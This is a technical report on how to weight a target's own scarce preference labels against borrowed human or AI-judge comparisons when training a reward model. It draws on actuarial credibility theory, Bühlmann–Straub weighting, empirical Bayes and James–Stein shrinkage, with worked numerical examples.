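# How much weight a reward model should give scarce direct feedback versus borrowed preference data

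## What a reward model learns from, and the choice between direct and borrowed labels

A reward model takes a prompt and a candidate response and returns a single number that estimates how good the response is. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. They also use reward models to pick the best of several finished answers. Developers usually build a reward model by taking a language model and adding a final layer that outputs the score.

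Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so the scores have to come from human judgement, usually as comparisons. Lambert gives a typical example in *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response explains that the atmosphere scatters short blue wavelengths more than long ones, and the other attributes the colour to light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff". An annotator picks the better response. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response together make one training example, called a pairwise comparison.

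### From comparisons to scores

Turning choices into scores takes a model of how people choose. The standard one dates from 1952 and bears the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives every item a positive strength p, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of the two strengths, p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). A neural network can output negative numbers, so reward modellers write p = e^r, where r is the network's score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r(A) leaves

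P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)), with Δ = r(A) − r(B).

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding five points to both doesn't change it. It is 50% for a gap of 0, 73% for a gap of 1, and 95% for a gap of 3.

Training adjusts the network so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. The loss for one comparison is

loss = −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected) = ln(1 + e^(−Δ)),

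where Δ is now the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and training lowers the average of this loss over the whole dataset. Suppose the two answers about the sky score 1.5 and 0.5. The model then gives the better answer a 73% chance. If the annotator picks it, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator picks the other one, Δ is −1 and the loss is 1.31. Each choice pushes on the gap with a force of one minus the probability the model had given it, so the surprising choice pushes almost three times as hard (0.73 against 0.27).

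Over many comparisons, these pushes balance when the model's probability matches the observed share. If people face the same kind of choice 100 times and take A 73 times, the best-fitting gap is ln(73/27), about 1. If they face it only ten times and take A seven times, the gap is 0.85, and changing one answer would move it to 0.41 or 1.39.

The loss contains no term for who made the choice, so a comparison from the person the model will serve affects the scores by the same rule as one from a stranger or another language model.

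### Direct and borrowed data

The target is the person, group or task whose preferences the reward model should represent. Direct labels are human judgements from the target, and n is their number. Borrowed data is everything else that helps the model learn the target's preferences, and m is its size.

The borrowed labels closest to direct ones come from other raters on the same task. General crowd data is less close. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes the Stanford Human Preferences dataset as 385,000 preferences inferred from Reddit. A later comment counts as preferred if it overtakes an earlier one in votes. Developers also borrow from related tasks and languages. The training pool for *RightDiff* (2026), a recent reward model, was about 109,000 comparisons from four public sources covering conversation, mathematics and code.

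The last kind comes from AI judges, which are language models used in place of human annotators. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gave its judges nearly the same written guideline that its human annotators used, plus up to eight example comparisons with their preference attributes. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) had language models write whole comparisons, turning survey answers from 100 people in each of 20 countries into roughly 500,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a dispreferred response.

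They did this because direct labels for most countries barely exist. PRISM, a preference dataset with participants from 75 countries, includes nine people from India, nine from Japan and one from Brazil, which Agarwal and colleagues judged too few to train on. When the target is one person, direct labels are scarce in every dataset. The first three rows below come from a comparison in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, who built the Community Alignment dataset. The last row comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies whether people like it when an assistant uses its memories of them.

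| Dataset | Comparisons | People | Comparisons per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 169,352 | 115 | not known |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 19 (median) |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 67 (median) |
| Memory study | 821 | 87 | 9 (mean) |

Filtering can make a small dataset much smaller. In the memory study, the researchers collected 972 judgements, not counting repeats, and dropped 151 for quality. They then fitted and tested their reward model on only the 291 clear preferences.

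Price explains much of the scarcity. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the annotator's labour for one human comparison costs $1.30 to $1.55, based on what a 2022 project paid its crowdworkers. Generating and labelling a comparison with open models costs one to two cents. For helpfulness data, a human comparison costs about 130 times as much as an AI one, so a team that spends 90% of its budget on humans still ends up with 14 AI comparisons for every human one.

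One rater per item may also be too few. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), a study of preferences over text and audio, found that moderately reliable labels take three to four raters per item, which triples the cost, and that good agreement multiplies the cost by nine. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the textbook behind the course, Lambert puts a smaller vendor contract at about $500,000 and reports that many new teams skip human data and use AI feedback or somebody else's reward model. Money helps less when the reward model is meant to learn one person's preferences, because that person will tire of answering questions long before a vendor runs out of annotators.

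### Why a borrowed label can differ from the target's

A borrowed label may favour response A where the target would choose B simply because the labeller made a random error. People do not always answer the same question the same way. When ten participants in the memory study judged the same pairs again three days later, they preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a PRISM rater who had scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Random errors like these fall on both sides of the truth, so they average out over more labels.

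The two people may instead want different things. Zhang and colleagues showed everyday chatbot prompts to nationally representative samples from five countries, 15,000 people in all, with answers written to express different values, such as traditional or secular ones. In every country, preferences varied widely, and a substantial share of respondents leaned clearly towards each combination of values. Averaging cannot remove a disagreement between two such people, because the disagreement contains no error. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) makes this point in arguing against treating all annotator disagreement as mismeasurement. More labels from the other person only give a better estimate of that person's preferences. Across many targets, though, real differences tend to fall on both sides of a common average, so a statistician with data on many targets can estimate how large they usually are.

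The remaining possibility is that the source's labels consistently miss the target's preference in the same direction. A simulation in *ABC-Align* (2026) models both this bias and random noise. The true reward is a weighted sum of a response's features. Random noise is drawn anew for every comparison, while the biased teacher scores responses with the true weights plus a fixed vector, drawn once. With more labels from that teacher, a reward model would reproduce the fixed vector more exactly. In a real case from the memory study, an AI judge chose the response that used the person's memories 67% of the time and an off-the-shelf reward model did so 81% of the time, compared with 45% for the people themselves.

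Agreement rates can't distinguish random errors from systematic ones. Banerjee and colleagues checked an AI judge against two human annotators on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with the annotators 72% and 76% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (80%). This is reassuring about how often the judge disagrees with people, but it doesn't show whether those disagreements follow a pattern. Two sources can each match the target three times in four even if one errs at random and the other errs whenever the longer answer is worse.

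Lambert, in *Lecture 7* of the course, repeats a rule of thumb from early debates about AI feedback that human data is noisy but has little consistent error, while AI data is less noisy but has more consistent error. This is a sensible starting assumption, but it probably understates the consistent error in human data. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters in a dataset of harm judgements also rated content as less harmful, by an average of 13 points out of 100, so their inconsistency did not cancel out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that a rater's changing state during a session also shifts the labels systematically. Direct labels can therefore contain consistent error, and a method that treats them as the truth will reproduce it.

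### Bias, variance and the weight between two sources

Statisticians sort the error of an estimate into two parts. Bias is the distance between the truth and the value the estimate would average out to over many repetitions of the data collection. Variance measures how far single repetitions scatter around that average. The mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth, is the sum of the two:

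mean squared error = bias² + variance.

Suppose a target prefers the shorter of two answers 60% of the time, and a developer who does not know this has ten direct labels. The developer scores each label 1 if the target chose the shorter answer and 0 if the target chose the longer one. A single label has variance σ² = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the average of ten has variance σ²/n = 0.024. Direct labels have no bias in this example, so the mean squared error is also 0.024. Its square root is about 0.15, so the developer's estimate typically misses by about 15 percentage points.

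The developer can also borrow 10,000 labels from people who prefer the shorter answer 75% of the time. The average of these labels has a variance below 0.00002, but it has a bias of 0.15, which is 0.0225 when squared. Borrowing another 90,000 labels would not change the bias. The sum of the variance and squared bias is the same whether the bias comes from a real difference in taste or a consistent error in the borrowed labels.

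With ten direct labels, then, the two sources are almost equally bad. The simplest way to use both is to train on all 10,010 labels together, and *Hidden Consensus* notes that fitting one reward model to pooled judgements is standard practice. But the direct labels then make up only a tenth of one percent of the data, and the estimate is 75%, as if the target had never answered. Nobody chose that weight, which follows from how many labels of each kind the developer could afford.

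Weighting the two sources equally does much better. The bias is half of 0.15, or 0.075, which squares to 0.0056, and the variance is a quarter of 0.024, or 0.006. The table gives the mean squared error of all three approaches as direct labels accumulate.

| Direct labels (n) | Direct only | Half and half | Everything pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0240 | 0.0116 | 0.0225 |
| 25 | 0.0096 | 0.0080 | 0.0224 |
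| 100 | 0.0024 | 0.0062 | 0.0221 |

With ten direct labels, an even split between direct and borrowed data has about half the error of either source alone. By 100 direct labels, the even split is worse than ignoring the borrowed data, because the borrowed data still adds bias but no longer reduces variance much. The right split therefore depends on the number of direct labels.

Banerjee and colleagues found something like the pooling problem in real data. They spent $13,000 on mixtures of human and AI comparisons, with 95% to 99% of the money going to humans, and trained language models on them without a separate reward model. On a summarisation task, one model won between 52% and 56% of its match-ups against reference summaries when trained on any of the mixtures, compared with 59% when trained on human data alone and 72% on AI data alone. Results were similar across nearly all models and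 tasks, and they advise practitioners to commit to a single source. The experiment doesn't fully support that advice, because the mixtures varied the number of comparisons from each source but not the weight each comparison had in training. The result is therefore evidence against unweighted mixing but leaves weighted mixing untested. An AI judge also decided the match-ups, which may have favoured the models trained on AI labels.

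The developer must still choose a weight for the direct labels, between the near-zero weight that pooling gives them and the 100% they get when used alone. The best weight is easy to calculate in the example because the 60% and the 75% are given. A real developer knows neither figure and cannot measure the gap between them precisely with ten labels. Credibility theory, which actuaries developed to price insurance from sparse claims records, avoids having to measure that gap by using a weight of n/(n + K), where n is the number of direct labels and K depends on how noisy single labels are and how much targets usually differ from one another.

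## The credibility formula and why its weight is optimal

In the 1910s American insurers had to set prices for workers' compensation, which pays employees who are injured at work. Whitney, in *The Theory of Experience Rating* (1918), considered a machine shop. If the insurer knows nothing else about the shop, it should charge the average rate for machine shops. But the shop also has its own accident record, which may be the better guide if the shop is large. The average and the record usually imply different prices, and the insurer needs one. In this report's terms, the shop is the target, its own accidents are the direct labels, and the other shops' records are the borrowed data.

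### The threshold for full credibility

Actuaries first asked how much data an insurer needs before it can rely on a record alone. In *How Extensive a Payroll Exposure Is Necessary to Give a Dependable Pure Premium?* (1914), Mowbray called an estimated cost dependable if it had a high probability of lying within a chosen distance of the true cost. To have a 90% chance of estimating a rate within 10% of its true value, an insurer needed to observe 4,605 workers for temporary disability, which affected about 5.5% of workers, and 448,264 for fatal accidents, which affected 0.06%.

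Later actuaries turned this into a rule for weighting. A record with at least the threshold of N claims has "full credibility" and gets a weight of 1. *An Introduction to Credibility Theory* (Longley-Cook, 1962) gives √(n/N) as the most common weight for a smaller record of n claims. A common choice of N was 1,082, which gives a 90% chance of being within 5%. The actuary Arthur Bailey named this approach limited fluctuation credibility because it limits how far chance can move a price.

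Suppose a developer applied the rule to a target that prefers the more concise of two answers about 60% of the time. To have a 90% chance of estimating that rate to within 5% of its true value (three percentage points), the developer would need N, about 722 direct labels. Ten direct labels would get a weight of √(10/722), or 0.12. With 722 or more, the developer would ignore the borrowed data.

The threshold is arbitrary, since the standards in Longley-Cook's table range from 271 to 10,623 claims. A more serious fault is that the calculation leaves out how much targets differ from one another. If they all had the same preferences, the developer should never ignore the borrowed data. If they differed widely, 0.12 would be far too little weight for ten direct labels.

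Whitney had already seen that the answer depends on these differences. If every shop were typical of its class, he wrote, there would be no problem. He judged it impractical to measure the spread of true accident rates within each class, so he made assumptions about it and, after several approximations, got a weight of the form n/(n + K), with the expected number of accidents in place of n. He left K to judgement. American insurers used formulas of this kind for decades, and Bailey, in *Credibility Procedures* (1950), conceded that their basis was "a profound mystery" to most people who met them. In *Experience Rating and Credibility* (1967), the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann gave a short proof that assumes no particular shape for any of the distributions. The next few paragraphs follow his proof.

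### Deriving the weight

Let θ be the target's true rate, here the share of comparisons in which it prefers the more concise answer, and let X̄ be the observed share among its n direct labels. Across targets, θ has mean μ and variance τ², the heterogeneity variance. Let σ² be the variance of a single label around its target's θ, averaged over targets.

Bühlmann considered only estimates of the form a + bX̄, a constant plus a multiple of the direct average. The task is to choose a and b so that the mean squared error

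E[(a + bX̄ − θ)²]

is as small as possible. The average E runs over the targets a developer might meet and over the labels each might give.

The error inside the brackets splits into two parts, b(X̄ − θ) and a − (1 − b)θ. The first part comes from having few labels. It averages to zero for every target, so when the developer squares the sum, the cross term vanishes. Since X̄ has a sampling variance of σ²/n, what remains is

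b²σ²/n + E[(a − (1 − b)θ)²].

Only the second term contains a. A constant lies closest to a varying quantity, in squared distance, when it equals that quantity's mean, so the best a is (1 − b)μ. The estimate therefore has to be a weighted average, with b on the direct labels and 1 − b on the general mean. Its error is

b²σ²/n + (1 − b)²τ².

This has the same form as the error in the earlier example with 10,000 borrowed labels, except that τ², the average squared gap over all targets, replaces the single squared gap, 0.15².

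Raising b increases the first term and reduces the second. The sum is smallest where its derivative is zero, which happens when bσ²/n = (1 − b)τ². Solving for b gives the credibility weight:

Z = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n) = n / (n + K), with K = σ²/τ².

K, the credibility constant, is large when individual labels are noisy or targets are similar. In both cases, the estimate stays closer to the general mean. Substituting Z into the error formula gives σ²/(n + K).

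### An example with ten labels

Suppose groups of users prefer concise answers 60% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between groups. Then μ = 0.6 and τ² = 0.01. A label from a group with rate θ has variance θ(1 − θ), which averages μ(1 − μ) − τ² = 0.24 − 0.01 = 0.23 across groups. So K = 0.23/0.01 = 23.

A new group chooses the concise answer in 8 of 10 comparisons. Its weight is Z = 10/33 = 0.30, and the estimate is

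0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.66.

The direct labels give a rate 20 percentage points above the general mean, but the final estimate is only 6 points above it. Statisticians use the term "shrinkage" for moving a noisy estimate toward a steadier value in this way.

The table shows how the weight and the estimate would change if the group kept choosing concise answers 80% of the time. The last two columns give the typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points, averaged over all groups.

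| Direct labels (n) | Weight (Z) | Estimate | Error, direct labels alone | Error, credibility estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | – | 10.0 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 15.2 | 8.3 |
| 23 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 10.0 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 4.8 | 4.3 |

With ten labels, borrowing removes almost half the error. With 100 it removes a tenth.

### Groups with different numbers of labels

Real targets rarely have equal numbers of labels. Bühlmann and Erwin Straub dealt with this in 1970, and most actuaries use their version. Each observation has a volume, such as a premium or a number of labels, and its variance is σ² divided by that volume. Each target then gets its own weight, Zᵢ = nᵢ/(nᵢ + K), with the same K for all targets.

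Pooling all the labels to estimate the general mean μ would let the largest group set it. The Bühlmann–Straub model, as described in *Credibility Clustering for Experience Rating* (van Rijn, Weber and Merz, 2026), instead weights each group's average in proportion to its Zᵢ. A group's average differs from μ both because its labels are few and because its preferences are different, so its variance around μ is τ² + σ²/nᵢ, which equals τ²/Zᵢ. Weighting by Zᵢ therefore makes each average's weight inversely proportional to its variance. With K = 23 and three groups of 10, 23 and 2,300 labels, pooling would give the largest group 99% of the weight. The Bühlmann–Straub model gives it 55%, because beyond a certain point, more labels from one group add information about that group but almost none about the others.

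Van Rijn and colleagues needed these weights to sort sectors of the economy into risk groups by death rate. Deaths among working people are rare, so a small sector may well have none. A standard clustering method run on the raw figures put such sectors in the lowest-risk group, and a single death could then move one to the highest. Shrinking each sector's figure first removes most of the effect of a single chance event. Ranking user groups by their raw preference for concise answers would have the same problem if some groups had supplied only three labels.

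### When the formula is the exact Bayesian answer

Bühlmann's proof finds the best estimate among straight-line functions of X̄. A Bayesian statistician would drop that restriction and compute the average of θ given the labels, starting from a prior distribution that describes how θ varies across targets. This average has the lowest mean squared error of any estimate, and under two common models the credibility formula gives exactly this average.

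The model for yes-or-no labels is the beta-binomial. The number of concise choices among n labels is binomial, and the prior for θ is a beta distribution, with density proportional to θ^(α−1)(1 − θ)^(β−1). Observing h concise choices adds h to α and n − h to β, and the mean of the resulting distribution is

(α + h) / (α + β + n).

Setting α = μK and β = (1 − μ)K turns this into Z(h/n) + (1 − Z)μ. In the example, α is 13.8 and β is 9.2, and eight concise choices out of ten give 21.8/33 = 0.66 again. Bailey proved this case in 1950.

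The prior therefore works like a set of earlier labels, 13.8 for the concise answer and 9.2 for the longer one. Mayerson, in *A Bayesian View of Credibility* (1964), used this interpretation to help actuaries decide how much they trusted a current rate. If the accident rate is 10% with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, prior knowledge is worth about 3,600 observations. With a standard deviation of two points, it is worth about 220. K is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so a modest error in estimating how much targets differ changes K a great deal.

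In the other exact case, the labels and the prior are both normally distributed. The Bayesian answer then weights each source by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. The direct average has precision n/σ² and the general mean has precision 1/τ². Multiplying both by σ² gives n and K. Whitney reached essentially this result in 1918 and compared it to finding the centre of gravity of two weights on a line.

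Outside such models the formula is an approximation, though often a close one. Suppose half the groups prefer concise answers 50% of the time and the other half 70%. The mean and standard deviation are still 0.6 and 0.10, so K is still 23. After a group makes 8 concise choices out of 10, the exact Bayesian estimate is 0.67 and the formula gives 0.66. After 70 out of 100, the group almost certainly belongs to the 70% half, so the exact estimate is 0.70, but the formula gives 0.68. If targets fall into distinct clusters, a method that identifies a target's cluster can do better than one that shrinks every estimate toward the overall mean.

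Statisticians in other fields know this estimate as the best linear unbiased prediction (BLUP). A linear mixed model writes each label as μ, plus an effect for the target with variance τ², plus noise with variance σ². The BLUP of the target's effect is Z(X̄ − μ), with μ estimated from the data. Morris, in *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay* (2026), notes that standard software for such models does the shrinking without reporting Z, so a developer who fits a random effect for each user is already using credibility weights. The prediction is unbiased only on average over all targets. For a group whose true rate is 80%, the estimate from ten labels would average 66%, which is 14 points too low.

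### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that targets are exchangeable, meaning that nothing known in advance distinguishes this target from the groups whose data it borrows. Targets may differ by any amount, as long as the developer cannot tell beforehand which way this one differs. In the derivation, this assumption makes μ the right guess for a target with no labels and τ² the right measure of how wrong that guess tends to be.

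Jang, in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), found the premise doubtful for self-driving cars. A street in Miami would get the same shrinkage as one in Phoenix, although the two cities differ in pedestrians, junctions and weather. Jang's alternative borrows more from cities that resemble the target, but it needs data on many groups. Jang had four cities and calculated that the advantage would become detectable at about twelve. A simpler fix is to replace μ with the average of similar groups. If the target is a team of lawyers, and lawyers are known to want long answers, the developer can shrink toward the average for other lawyers and only has to assume that lawyers are exchangeable with one another. Borrowed labels with a consistent bias also break the premise, but this fix doesn't help with them because their average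 is no longer μ.

The labels must also be independent, given the target's true rate, and must all measure that same rate, so that the sampling variance is σ²/n. Ten comparisons made in one sitting may all be affected by the labeler's mood or the same misreading of the instructions. If the errors of any two labels have a correlation of 0.1, ten labels carry as much information as 5.3 independent ones. Z falls from 0.30 to 0.19, and the estimate falls from 0.66 to 0.64. Bühlmann pointed out that the proof still holds if the correct variance replaces σ²/n. A developer who doesn't notice the correlation, however, will trust the direct labels too much. Morris adds that a client's own record and the benchmark often share errors too, which the standard derivation leaves out. Something similar could happen if the target and the other groups all judged answers through the same misleading interface.

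The proof takes σ² and τ² as known. Bühlmann wrote in 1967 that nobody had yet worked on estimating them from data, and actuaries later developed methods to do it. The formula tolerates moderate errors in these values. Suppose the true between-group standard deviation is 0.10 and the developer believes it is 0.05. K becomes 95, ten labels get a weight of 0.10, and the typical error rises from 8.3 points to 9.2. If the developer believes it is 0.20, K becomes 5, the weight becomes 0.67, and the error rises to 10.6 points. That is still well below the 15.2 points from using the direct labels alone, but slightly worse than ignoring them and using the general mean.

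A single K also requires the ratio of σ² to τ² to be the same for every target. Morris tested this on the commercial car insurance results of 96 American companies. The estimate of a single K for all the companies was about 17,500, in units of premium. Separate estimates for small, medium and large companies were about 580, 9,200 and 51,400. The single K therefore gave a typical small company's own record a weight of 0.16, whereas the estimate for small companies implied 0.85. In later years, small companies' results differed from the benchmark by about four times as much as the formula had predicted. A developer could have the same problem if the users with few labels also had the most unusual tastes.

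"Optimal" here means having the least squared error, averaged over all targets. Squaring penalizes an overestimate as much as an underestimate of the same size, and averaging allows large errors for a few unusual targets in exchange for smaller errors for the many ordinary ones. For a group whose true rate is 80%, two standard deviations above the mean, ten direct labels alone would typically miss by 12.6 points and the credibility estimate by 14.5. Bailey, whom Longley-Cook quotes, openly accepted this trade. An insurer that sets thousands of rates can require them to be unbiased as a group rather than individually.

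Bühlmann thought that minimizing squared error was too weak a justification for the formula, and offered another that he credited to Paul Thyrion. The premiums of clients with the same claims record should together cover their claims. For preferences, this means that among all groups that chose the concise answer in 8 of 10 comparisons, the average true rate should equal the estimate. In the beta-binomial model, both are 66%. This is a good reason to use the formula even for a developer who doesn't care about squared error, because from ten labels alone the developer can't tell which groups have unusual preferences and which got that result by chance.

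### What follows for mixing direct and borrowed data

No fixed weight is right for every target. The even split in the earlier example gave direct labels too little weight once there were 100 of them, but a fixed weight can also be too high. Suppose a developer always gives direct labels a weight of 30%, which is correct for ten labels when K is 23. For a target with only two labels, the typical error is 12.3 points, compared with 10.0 if the developer ignores those labels. The weight should also never reach 1, though it did under the threshold rule. The formula's weight reaches 90% at 9K labels, or 207 in the example, and keeps rising slowly.

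The general mean is exactly as accurate as K direct labels, because its mean squared error when used alone is τ², which equals σ²/K. Combining it with n direct labels gives an error of σ²/(n + K), the same as n + K direct labels without borrowing, so n + K is the effective number of labels. In the example, borrowing raises that number from 10 to 33, or from 100 to 123. Banerjee and colleagues estimated that each human comparison costs $1.30 to $1.55, so the 23 borrowed labels would save $30 to $36 per target on this one question. The saving is larger when groups are more alike, since K is about 600 for a between-group standard deviation of 0.02 but only 5 for one of 0.20.

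K does not depend on m, the size of the borrowed data, because the derivation treats μ as known. In practice the developer estimates μ, and Whitney's original analysis allowed for an uncertain class average by adding its variance to τ². The number of groups behind the borrowed data then matters more than the number of labels. If all the borrowed data comes from one other group, the gap between that group and the target has variance 2τ², because both differ from μ. A million labels from that group are worth 11.5 direct labels, while large samples from each of ten groups are worth about 21.

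## Estimating how much targets differ

Calculating the credibility constant K = σ²/τ² requires estimates of two variances. A developer can estimate σ², the noise in a single label, from any group that has supplied a few dozen labels. The heterogeneity variance τ² is harder to estimate because it measures how much the groups' true rates differ, and nobody observes the true rates. The observed rates differ more on average than the true rates do, because chance pushes each one up or down.

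### Subtracting the noise

Suppose there are k groups, and group i chooses the concise answer at an observed rate yᵢ. These rates vary around the general mean with a variance of τ² plus the sampling variance. The developer can measure the total and estimate the sampling variance, and subtracting one from the other leaves

τ̂² = max(0, s² − v̄).

Here s² = Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²/(k − 1) is the variance of the observed rates, and v̄ is the average of the groups' sampling variances, yᵢ(1 − yᵢ)/nᵢ. If s² falls below v̄ by chance, the formula returns zero, because a variance cannot be negative. Statisticians call this a method-of-moments estimate because it sets an observed variance equal to its expected value and solves for the unknown. Most research on such estimates comes from meta-analysis, which combines several studies of one question, and each study there corresponds to a group here. Veroniki, Jackson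 and colleagues (2015), in *Methods to estimate the between‐study variance and its uncertainty in meta‐analysis*, describe 16 estimators of τ² and list this one under the names Hedges and Olkin.

Suppose five groups made 40 comparisons each and chose the concise answer at rates of 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70. The variance of the five rates is 0.00625, and the average sampling variance is 0.00588. The difference between them gives a τ̂² of 0.00038 and a K of about 627, so each group's own labels get a weight of 40/667, or 0.06. The table shows how the result changes if the last group chooses the concise answer slightly more or less often.

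| Concise choices in the last group | K | Weight (Z) | Last group's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 of 40 (0.675) | infinite | 0 | 0.595 |
| 28 of 40 (0.700) | 627 | 0.06 | 0.606 |
| 29 of 40 (0.725) | 129 | 0.24 | 0.633 |
| 30 of 40 (0.750) | 66 | 0.38 | 0.663 |

The weight on every group's own labels rises sixfold if two more of the 200 labels favor the concise response, and falls to zero if one fewer does. Shrinkage is supposed to steady the estimates, but between the first row and the last, the last group's estimate moves 6.8 points, almost as much as its raw rate, which moves 7.5. Dividing each sampling variance by 39 instead of 40, which removes a small bias, also raises K from 627 to 1,074.

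The estimate τ̂² is unstable here because it is a small difference between two uncertain numbers. A confidence interval shows how uncertain it is, and Veroniki and colleagues recommend computing one with the Q-profile method, which keeps every value of τ² that would make the observed spread unsurprising. With 28 concise choices in the last group, the 95% interval for the standard deviation between groups runs from 0 to about 21 percentage points. With 30, it runs from 0 to about 27. The two datasets therefore support almost the same conclusions about τ, although one K is nearly ten times the other.

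### Learning the prior from many groups

Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior distribution from the data of many groups, then apply it to each group. Herbert Robbins introduced the name. In *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics* (1956), he considered someone who faces the same estimation problem repeatedly without knowing the prior. The solution for yes-or-no data amounts to holding out one label from each group. Suppose many groups have ten labels each. Among the groups that chose the concise answer in seven of their first nine comparisons, the share that chose it again in the tenth estimates their average true rate of choosing it. That average is the Bayesian estimate for any group with seven out of nine.

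Robbins's method requires no assumption about the shape of the prior, so it would work even if the groups fell into distinct clusters. But it gives up one label per group and needs very many groups. With 20 groups, only about three would have exactly seven out of nine.

A second line of work needs far fewer groups. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean*, showed that estimating several normal means separately, each by its own observed value, is not the best one can do. Five years later James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave an explicit improvement. Express each group's observed value Xᵢ as a distance from some fixed guess, in units that make its sampling variance 1, and let S be the sum of the squared distances. The James–Stein estimator multiplies every Xᵢ by

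1 − (k − 2)/S.

If there are three or more groups and the sampling variance is known, the total expected squared error is lower than that of the separate values, whatever the true values are.

The proof is short. The estimator subtracts gᵢ = (k − 2)Xᵢ/S from each observed value. Writing θᵢ for the true value and expanding the square gives a total error of

k − 2E[Σgᵢ(Xᵢ − θᵢ)] + E[Σgᵢ²].

For normal data, integration by parts turns the first expectation into E[Σ∂gᵢ/∂Xᵢ], which equals (k − 2)²E[1/S]. The second expectation has the same value. The total error is therefore k − (k − 2)²E[1/S], compared with k for the separate values. With two groups, k − 2 is zero, so the estimator leaves the separate values unchanged.

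The theorem doesn't require the groups to be exchangeable or even related, but it guarantees little improvement when they aren't. If every true value equals the guess, the total error falls from k to 2, but the gain shrinks to almost nothing as the true values move away from the guess. The guarantee also covers only the total error, so the estimate for a single group can get worse.

Efron and Morris (1975) explained the result in terms of a prior in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*. If the true values are normally distributed around the guess with variance τ², the right weight on a group's own data is 1 − 1/(1 + τ²), and (k − 2)/S is an unbiased estimate of 1/(1 + τ²). The James–Stein estimator is then the credibility formula with Z estimated from the data. If the groups' own average replaces the fixed guess, k − 3 replaces k − 2 and the theorem needs at least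 four groups.

Their best-known example takes 18 baseball players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season and predicts their batting averages for the rest of the season. The estimator gave a player's own record a weight of 0.21, which corresponds to a K of about 170 times at bat. Its total squared error was 5.01, against 17.56 for the players' own early averages, and its predictions were closer for 15 of the 18 players. It did worse for the other three, including Roberto Clemente, an outstanding hitter. It pulled his average down from .400 to .290, and he went on to hit .346.

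The example strongly supports shrinking but gives little evidence that the exact weight matters. The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* reports that, on the untransformed averages, the James–Stein estimates had 28% of the squared error of the raw ones. Predicting the common average of .265 for every player would have given 32%. The subtraction formula's weight of 0.11, about half the James–Stein weight, would have given 29%.

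By the chapter's formula, estimating the weight raises the mean squared error by a fraction 2K/(kn) over what a known K would give. With K = 23 and 50 groups of ten labels, the increase is 9%, and the typical error rises from 8.3 points to 8.7. With only ten groups, the increase is 46% and the typical error is 10.1 points, no better than using the general mean for everyone. Setting negative weights to zero removes part of the added error.

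### Groups of unequal size

The subtraction formula counts every group equally. A group with four labels can only have an observed rate of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and a few such groups will swamp the variance of the others. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML), the usual method in mixed-model software, gives them less influence. It finds the τ² that satisfies

τ² = Σwᵢ²[(yᵢ − μ̂)² − vᵢ] / Σwᵢ² + 1/Σwᵢ, with wᵢ = 1/(vᵢ + τ²),

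where vᵢ is the group's sampling variance and μ̂ is the average weighted by wᵢ. Because τ² appears on both sides, the software starts from a guess, computes the weights, updates τ² and repeats until it stops changing. A negative value again becomes zero. The last term corrects for having estimated the mean from the same data. Ordinary maximum likelihood leaves it out and gives estimates that are too low. In the original five-group example, it would give zero.

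Veroniki and colleagues favour REML for continuous data and an alternative by Paule and Mandel for both continuous and yes-or-no data. The Paule–Mandel method picks the τ² at which Σwᵢ(yᵢ − μ̂)² equals its expected value, k − 1. They based these recommendations on their own judgement and on simulations that used different conditions and did not always agree. An older weighted formula by DerSimonian and Laird is still the most widely used, according to *From Five‐Number Summary to Absolute Heterogeneity*, a recent review. Neither REML nor Paule–Mandel improves on the simple subtraction in the five-group example, because both reduce to it when all sampling variances are equal.

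Efron and Morris analysed the prevalence of toxoplasmosis in 36 cities in El Salvador, using blood tests of 5,171 people spread very unevenly across the cities. The city with the highest observed rate was 29% above expectation, with a standard error of 30 points, and they shrank its figure to 3.5%. The second-highest was 21% above expectation, with a standard error of only 4 points, so its figure fell only to 19% and it moved ahead of the first. Even with 36 cities, the likely values of τ² ranged from 0.0040 to 0.0372, which makes K uncertain by a factor of nine.

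### Few groups and false zeros

The precision of τ̂² depends more on the number of groups than on the number of labels. With equal groups and roughly normal rates, its standard error as a fraction of τ² is √(2/(k − 1))/Z. For five groups, this is at least 71% even with unlimited labels. If K is 23, five groups of 40 labels give a standard error larger than τ² itself, and cutting it to half of τ² takes about 21 such groups. For a fixed total number of labels, about K labels per group is best. One label per group gives no information about τ², because a single yes-or-no label has variance μ(1 − μ) however much the groups differ.

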